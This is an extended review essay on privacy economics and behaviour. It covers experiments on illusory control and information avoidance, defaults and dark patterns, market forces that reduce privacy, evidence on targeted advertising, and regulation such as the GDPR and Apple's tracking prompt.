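In Brandimarte and colleagues' first experiment, students answered up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site. The researchers told 67 of them that the site would publish every profile, and 65 that it would publish a random half. Students in the second group were less likely to have their answers published, yet they answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers conclude that the random draw made students feel less in control.

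Another possible explanation is that students saw less point in answering if nobody might read the result. The researchers reply that the difference was greatest for intrusive questions, and that both groups wrote about the same amount in answer to questions that simply took effort. This makes that explanation unlikely, but the experiment changed certainty and control together, and students may just have found the lottery unsettling.

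A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied whether the site would be open to students only or to faculty as well. When publication was random, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could read their answers, but the larger audience mattered much less when publication was certain. The researchers interpret this as a sign that focusing on whether information will be released distracts people from who will see it.

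The third experiment gave some of its 134 participants more control over whether their answers were published. All of them were asked ten questions about matters such as stealing and drug use. For one group, answering a question automatically gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. The others could answer privately or allow publication by ticking a box, and they had either one box for the whole survey or one for each question. The boxes started out unticked, so these groups had better protection, but they released more answers, especially when each question had its own box. Everyone who had a single box ticked it. One of these groups could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify, and every member agreed.

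Brandimarte and colleagues claim that people responded to irrelevant factors and overlooked relevant ones. They do not claim that participants revealed too much, since no objective standard exists for that.

The name "illusory control" is slightly misleading, because participants really did control what the researchers published. They may have neglected how others could use it afterwards. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that having a choice does not generally create an illusion of control. Their result is evidence against the idea that offering choices makes people imagine powers they lack, but not against the idea that real control over one risk distracts people from another.

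Evidence from Facebook is consistent with the experiments, but it has an innocent explanation. *Assessing the Impact of Granular Privacy Controls on Content Sharing and Disclosure* found that users wrote more wall posts and fewer private messages after the company introduced finer privacy controls in December 2009. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Controls and Disclosure Behavior* (Airoldi, Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2015), describes the change as immediate and lasting. However, someone who can hide a post from her boss may sensibly share it with her friends, when previously she would have shared it with nobody. *Fitness Tracker Information and Privacy Management* interprets the result this way. If that is right, the new controls helped people regulate their boundaries rather than misleading them.

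In a study by James Mourey and Ari Waldman, people shared less when companies put them in charge of their privacy and more when companies said that they themselves were managing it, according to DePaul University's *Privacy policies influence consumer behavior online, new study finds*. Cofone cites the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that control makes people more willing to share. Perhaps telling people that they are responsible for their privacy makes them think about risk, whereas a tick box reassures them. If so, the effect depends on how a company presents control, and the article's table states the effect too generally.

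Other findings in this field have not held up well. *Is it the typeset or the type of statistics?* (2013), which Brandimarte and Acquisti co-wrote, tried to reproduce a finding that people disclose less when questions are in a hard-to-read font. It found no reliable effect and suggested that the original result came from the choice of statistical test. In *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, attempts to raise students' awareness of privacy or their trust in it had little or no effect on what they revealed. Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three influential studies of social networks and found most effects in the original direction, but the negative link between privacy concern and disclosure became positive.

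*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included the control effect among 30 tests of whether AI models can stand in for human participants. In some configurations, the simulated users showed the opposite effect. This is a reason to be careful about using such simulations to design privacy settings, but it doesn't settle whether the effect is robust in people.

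### Avoiding the answer

If ignorance were the main problem, people would check the privacy consequences of a choice whenever checking was free. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, tested this by offering online workers a bonus for sharing their Facebook profile with the researcher. When workers chose directly between privacy and 50 cents, 67% kept their profile private. In another group, most refused even $2.50.

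A third group also chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, but had to click a button to see which option protected their privacy. Clicking was instant and free, and might have shown that the private option also paid the bonus. Yet 56% did not click, and only 40% kept their profile private when doing so cost 50 cents. Many people who would have refused an open offer for their data seem to have been willing to take the money if they could avoid learning whether it exposed their data.

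Some people may not have bothered to click, but that cannot be the whole explanation. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2022), a study of 6,421 experimental subjects, found that a wish to protect one's image explains less than half as much avoidance as the usual experimental design suggests. But Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, reports that the pattern did not appear when both options concerned only money.

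The research happened to span the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. At the scandal's height, 64% of people facing the open choice protected their profiles, about the same as before. Among those who had to click, the share rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 46% within forty days. The scandal seems to have briefly made people more willing to look, without much changing how they valued privacy.

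### Defaults, dark patterns and plain questions

Firms can take advantage of these tendencies through design. A default requires no decision, so it works on people who are busy or unsure of what they want. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards what benefits the firm. Oyserman and Schwarz give an example that one of them came across while they were writing their commentary. The top result of a search for the percentage of people who use the internet led to a site with a green button for accepting cookies and a small-print instruction to press F1 for more information, but pressing F1 did nothing.

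Transparency tools can also raise disclosure. *The Impact of Shared Information Presentation Time on Users' Privacy-Regulation Behavior* recounts Catherine Tucker's finding that people clicked on personalised advertisements more often when a website gave them privacy options. In *Demand for Privacy from Data Brokers*, Collis, Sen and Wu (2022) showed people how much of their own data was already exposed. About 25% of them revised the value they put on privacy, compared with 15 to 16% of a control group. The revisions tended to be downward, perhaps because people decided there was little left to protect. Earlier research by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that a firm's privacy assurances can also backfire, sometimes making people reveal less.

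Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt makes it equally simple to allow tracking or ask the app not to track. Estimates vary with the method, but most have found that more people refuse than agree. Previously, apps could track users unless they found the setting that limited it, and few did, so their inaction was poor evidence that they were content with tracking. However, Apple changed the default, the wording and the visibility of the choice all at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Refusing also has no obvious downside for users, so their responses don't show how much they would give up for privacy.

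### When privacy never comes to mind

In the present-bias explanation, people weigh privacy against something else and get the weighting wrong. Oyserman and Schwarz doubt that people usually weigh privacy at all. People go online to buy a dress, find a restaurant or talk to friends, and pursuing that goal makes unrelated concerns less likely to occur to them. Someone shopping for a dress then sees a cookie notice as an obstacle to buying it. When people do think about privacy, it is often at the payment stage, when they worry about stolen card details. By then they have already revealed what they were looking for and what they liked.

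Oyserman and Schwarz add that people bring the habits of ordinary conversation to their devices. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions expects a cooperative answer and does not suspect the stranger of collecting information. In the same way, users assume that a website asks only for what it needs and that a privacy summary would mention anything important. Devices with human voices and friendly personalities strengthen the habit. When a privacy policy is hard to read, people may also conclude that understanding it is impossible, though they could instead take the difficulty as a sign of how much the company wants their agreement.

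This account fits the earlier shopping experiments better than it fits Svirsky's, whose participants knew that privacy was at stake and still did not look. Oyserman and Schwarz also begin by saying that people online do not act as if they care about privacy, and they attribute this claim to the article that disputes it.

Much of the commentary applies research from other fields to privacy, and some of it is openly conjectural. The authors suspect, for instance, that compared with people typing a search, people talking to Alexa or Siri worry more about the kind of privacy they expect from another person and less about companies pooling their data. An experiment could test this by giving people the same task by voice and by keyboard and asking what worried them. The same reasoning would apply to AI chatbots, which can hold a friendly conversation for much longer than the voice assistants of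 2020 could.

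## How markets reduce the supply of privacy, and what could restore it

Even a consumer with none of these weaknesses can choose only from what companies offer, and Acquisti and colleagues argue that market forces keep shrinking that choice. Private products exist, including VPNs, encrypted messaging and search engines that do not track their users, and some large technology companies advertise privacy. But the same consumer still walks past cameras, rents cars that record where she drives, and uses apps that pass her data to companies she has never heard of.

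### Why firms collect so much

Companies want more records of what people do because recording has become much cheaper and they have learned to earn more from the records. Acquisti (2023), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, credits the economist Hal Varian with identifying part of the mechanism in 1996. A court record in a filing cabinet, for instance, is public in principle, but few people will travel to read it. Once it is online, looking it up takes almost no effort, and many more people do.

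In the 1970s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a reason to expect firms to spend too much on gathering information. Information can be valuable to its owner just because it moves money away from someone else. Suppose a shop sells a coat for $50, then spends $3 on data showing that one customer would pay $60, and charges her $60. The shop is $7 better off and the customer is $10 worse off, so together they lose $3. Hirshleifer was not writing specifically about personal data, and the argument holds fully only where information produces nothing new. If the data lead the customer to a coat she likes better, her gain may outweigh the cost.

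In a 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose two companies offer map apps and both promise to protect their users' data. One keeps its promise and gives up the $2 a month per user it could earn by selling the data. Users who cannot tell which company is honest will not pay that company $2 more a month, so it either starts selling data or closes.

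Competition does little to correct this where network effects are strong, that is, where a service becomes more useful as more people use it. A company with a popular search engine can also use the data it collects to launch a good map service, which brings in more data for the next product. Acquisti and colleagues accept that this may give users better services, but it also leaves users with fewer alternatives.

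### When other people join

Suppose a woman values keeping her data private at 10. A social network is worth only 4 to her when few of her friends use it, so she stays out. After most of them join, it is worth 15 to her, so she joins too, although she still values her privacy at 10. Her choice shows only that she values privacy at less than 15, but someone who saw just that she had joined might conclude that she had stopped caring about it.

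This is a privacy externality, the harm that other people's use of a service that collects a lot of data does to those who would rather avoid it. These numbers alone don't show that she has lost anything, since joining leaves her with a net gain of 5. She is worse off if her friends' move also takes away something she had before. Suppose they used to make plans by group text, which was worth 12 to her without giving up any privacy, and they abandon it for the network. Her net gain falls from 12 to 5, even though she joined voluntarily.

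Jagadish points out that people have to share information even to get basic services such as utilities. Acquisti and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, companies may stop offering private options.

People who join a service can also expose others who never do. Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) recount that Cambridge Analytica obtained data on more than 71 million people through the 270,000 who installed a personality quiz on Facebook. For each person who installed it, the company obtained data on about 263 others who had not.

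### The rising cost of hiding

A little privacy is easy to get, since anyone can leave their social security number off their Facebook profile. Using a VPN takes money and some technical confidence, and hiding most of one's activity from trackers is close to impossible. Each further step is harder than the last, partly because tracking companies respond to users' defenses. Advertisers first followed people between websites with cookies. When users began to manage these, the industry turned to flash cookies, which a separate program stored outside the browser's own cookie files. When users found tools against those, companies moved to device fingerprinting, which recognises a computer or phone by its combination of settings, such as screen size and installed fonts, so there is no file for the user to delete.

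Withholding sensitive facts does not help much if companies can work them out from harmless ones. Acquisti and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed in 2008 that they could identify some of the people whose film ratings Netflix had released without names, by comparing the ratings with public reviews elsewhere. Acquisti's later chapter points out that sharing a jogging route may bring the runner fitness tips or unwanted advertisements, but that someone killed a former submarine commander in the Russian city of Krasnodar in 2023 and may have traced him through a running app. People cannot easily decide which facts to protect when the danger depends on what somebody later does with them.

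### Whether people want too much privacy

This may explain why people get less privacy than they want, but they might want too much of it. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that privacy protection slowed the adoption of electronic medical records, which can save infants' lives. Laura Derksen and co-authors studied electronic records that help clinics trace HIV patients and prevent deaths, and counted patients' refusal to be traced as a drawback of privacy.

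Acquisti replies that the HIV patients have too little privacy. They avoid tracing because they cannot trust clinics to keep their condition secret, and better protection would make them more willing to take part. He cites another study by Miller and Tucker, which found that laws giving people control over who else could see their genetic data encouraged them to get tested. This is a good answer for medicine, where patients and doctors mostly want the same thing, but it works less well for a company whose customers would still refuse to share their data if they knew exactly what it did with it.

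For commercial data, Acquisti and colleagues also argue that nobody has established how much consumers share in the gains, and that economic calculations omit much of what consumers lose.

### Who gains from targeted advertising

The advertising industry says everyone benefits from behavioural targeting, which chooses advertisements by tracking what people do online. "Secrets and Likes" cites an estimate by Garrett Johnson and co-authors that each consumer who opts out costs publishers and ad exchanges about $8.50. It contrasts this with a 2019 poll by the trade publication Digiday, in which 45% of publishing executives said that behavioural targeting had brought no notable benefit and 23% said that it had reduced their advertising revenue. The two findings are compatible because the estimate compares individual users, while the poll records executives' impressions of their whole business.

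Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) collect other estimates in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*. When Google disabled cookies for a random group of users, publishers' average revenue fell by 52%, although Google measured only payments through its own platform. A study of 42 million ad impressions at 100 publishers found a 24% loss, and a study of one large media company found that cookies may have raised revenue by as little as 4%.

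None of these studies shows what publishers would earn if advertisers could track nobody. When only some users are untrackable, advertisers can move their money to the rest. Acquisti gives the example of a golf shop that once had to advertise in places golfers read. With tracking, it can reach the same readers on cheaper sites, so the golf publisher loses bargaining power and the tracking company gains it. Publishers could therefore earn more from each tracked reader and still earn less overall.

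Advertisers may not gain much either. In a field experiment by Thomas Frick, Rodrigo Belo and Rahul Telang, the ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the advertisements but charged the merchant about 8.12%. Merchants may keep paying because competitors would otherwise take their customers.

Researchers have paid the least attention to consumers. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) compared products from targeted advertisements with products from ordinary search results. The advertised products tended to cost more and come from lower-quality vendors. However, the time saved searching may make up for the higher price, and targeted advertisements gave lesser-known sellers a better chance. In another study co-written by Acquisti, a field experiment on ad blockers, people who installed one regretted fewer purchases, and people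 who removed one became less satisfied with what they had bought. Because that experiment concerned blocking advertisements in general, it provides less evidence about tracking.

Acquisti has put the conclusion more strongly in public. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* quotes him as saying there is "little robust empirical evidence" that anyone but the data intermediaries benefits. This fairly describes overall welfare, but publishers seem to earn more from individual users they can track. A lack of evidence that consumers benefit also does not show that they lose.

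### Economic dark matter

Some harms from lost privacy have a cost in principle but are too varied to add up. Acquisti's later chapter gives examples of both minor and severe harms. Trackers slow down web pages, and blocking them can save up to about a quarter of a second per page, or up to two and a half hours a year for someone who opens 100 pages a day. At the other extreme, Mississippi prosecutors charged Latice Fisher with second-degree murder in 2017 after a failed pregnancy, and drew heavily on her search history. She spent time in jail before the case was dismissed.

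It is hard to see what a price would mean for other effects, such as those on freedom, dignity and fairness. Acquisti and colleagues call these effects economic dark matter because they are real but nobody can quantify them.

Market prices leave out values that nobody can measure, which is a reason to distrust the market outcome. A company that bears none of the harm when people become afraid to look things up will collect more data than it would if it had to pay for that harm, however large or small it is. But data also has benefits that its collectors do not capture, such as medical discoveries, and many of those are hard to price too. Economic dark matter could therefore exist on both sides, so it cannot show that people have too little privacy without some judgement about which side is larger.

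In his later chapter, Acquisti proposes changing the burden of proof. Economists tend to want evidence of measurable net harm before a government steps in. He would instead ask for evidence that companies could not provide the same services with more privacy. This changes which side wins when the evidence is missing, but it does not provide that evidence. A society can also treat privacy as a right and accept some economic loss to protect it. That position is coherent, but it does not depend on a claim about market failure.

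Mulligan and colleagues see these unmeasurable values as privacy's political strength. They argue that people's scattered interests in controlling their own information often fail to motivate political action, but that appeals to privacy as something society depends on do motivate it. If so, worsening conditions could revive support for privacy. Acquisti, however, fears that economic arguments are crowding out the others. He notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, linked privacy to "fundamental human rights" in its 1980 guidelines but called it a "fundamental value" in the 2013 revision. He counts the word "economic" seven times in the first version and 48 times in the second, although "right" also rose, from 32 to 61.

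In *Reasons For Both Pessimism And Optimism*, their 2020 reply to the commentaries, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein found the commentaries possibly bleaker about the present than their own article, but more hopeful about improvement. They were encouraged by the court victories for consumers that Jagadish described and by the renewed collective interest that Mulligan and colleagues saw. They also counted Oyserman and Schwarz as optimists for proposing public information campaigns, although a 2015 review by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein had judged information inadequate on its own.

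### Three remedies that need a fourth

Nudges change how a choice is presented without removing any option. For example, a social network can make profiles private by default, or a phone can show its owner how often apps have shared her location. Nudges have worked moderately well in trials. But platforms control the screens where nudges would appear and earn money from disclosure, so they have little reason to adopt the most effective ones.

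Kenneth Laudon proposed in 1996 giving people property rights in their data so that they could sell access to it. Acquisti and colleagues doubt that people could set sensible prices, and the gift-card experiment supports that doubt. They also worry that only the affluent would keep their privacy, and note that some people would find the trade as objectionable as selling organs. The main practical obstacle is that companies already control the most valuable data, such as a person's latest search, because it comes from her dealings with them. They are unlikely to give up ownership voluntarily, so a new data market would operate alongside the existing tracking instead of replacing it. Facts about one person are often facts about her friends too, so any of them could sell information about the others, as the Cambridge Analytica case suggests.

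In a later chapter, Acquisti cites "Secrets and Likes" to help explain why markets for personal data have not developed. In a January 2023 draft, he wrote that the markets Laudon had imagined "still do not exist". By July he had changed this to "remain elusive" and added the lack of well-defined legal property rights to the main reasons. That addition brings the chapter closer to the view in "Secrets and Likes" that data markets cannot do much without a law to support them.

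Privacy-enhancing technologies protect personal data while still allowing communication or analysis. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Acquisti and co-authors studied what this would do to education funding based on census data. The noise misdirected some money, but far less than existing errors in the data did. A public agency can adopt such a method once for everyone, whereas consumers have to find and install separate tools for email, browsing and phone apps. This places the heavy burden described above on them, and many do not know the tools exist.

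Each of these remedies therefore needs someone to impose it widely, by requiring private defaults, assigning ownership or building protection into products. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that this takes comprehensive regulation. Apple's tracking prompt is a counterexample, because it made it easy for iPhone owners to refuse tracking without a law requiring it. But Apple could do this only because it controls the iPhone, and some critics suspect that it was also strengthening its hold on the market. Apple could also change the prompt if its interests changed.

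### What regulation has achieved

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is an obvious but imperfect test of the call for regulation. Acquisti and colleagues want baseline protection that does not depend on each person's choices, but the GDPR often lets companies process data if users consent. Bernd Skiera and co-authors estimated that a user would need 79 minutes a day to make every permission decision for each new publisher she visited.

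Researchers have mostly looked for harm done by the law. Samuel Goldberg and co-authors found that recorded page views at 1,084 firms fell by 11.1% and recorded revenue by 13.3%, but part of the drop may be due to the firms recording less. Rebecca Janßen and co-authors found that about a third of apps left Google's app store and that the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. Moradi and colleagues answer that many of the departing apps had few users and no recent updates. This explains the departures better than it explains the fall in new apps, because the arrival of successful new apps fell by a similar proportion.

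News sites seem to have coped better. Vincent Lefrere and co-authors compared European and American sites and found no significant effect on how much new content the European sites produced or how much people engaged with it on social media. Tracking on the European sites fell at first relative to the American ones. Another study, of over 900 news sites, found that government intervention reduced dark patterns in consent boxes. These gains in privacy are modest, and they do not show that people now have as much of it as they want.

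Moradi and colleagues consider Apple's prompt a better test than the GDPR, which regulators have enforced inconsistently. The number of apps in Apple's store fell after the change but later rose above its previous level, and another study found substantially fewer fraud complaints. But among the companies most dependent on Meta's advertising, revenue was 39.4% lower, which the researchers describe as lost growth rather than an absolute decline. The evidence counts against predictions that limits on tracking would ruin free online services, but it does not show that such limits are harmless.

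MSI (2024), a paper by Jean-Pierre Dubé and co-authors for the Marketing Science Institute, objects that compliance costs fall disproportionately on small businesses. It also asks whether privacy is a benefit for the privileged, since companies may have too little data on disadvantaged consumers to serve them well. Acquisti and colleagues have almost the opposite concern about data markets, which they fear would make privacy available only to the rich.

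According to Moradi and colleagues, Dubé and co-authors also call privacy regulation paternalistic, because it imposes the belief that consumers should care more about privacy. Moradi and colleagues cite "Secrets and Likes" in reply, arguing that consumers already care but face obstacles in acting on it. This reply supports a rule that makes privacy the default and lets people change it, but it is a weaker defence of a ban on targeted advertising, which would also bind people who would happily trade their data for two dollars.

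US states have gone further than Congress on privacy. Thirteen had passed broad privacy laws by spring 2024, and others followed. The country still had no comprehensive federal law when those of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect on 1 January 2026. Most state laws let residents opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, so tracking stays on for anyone who does not opt out.
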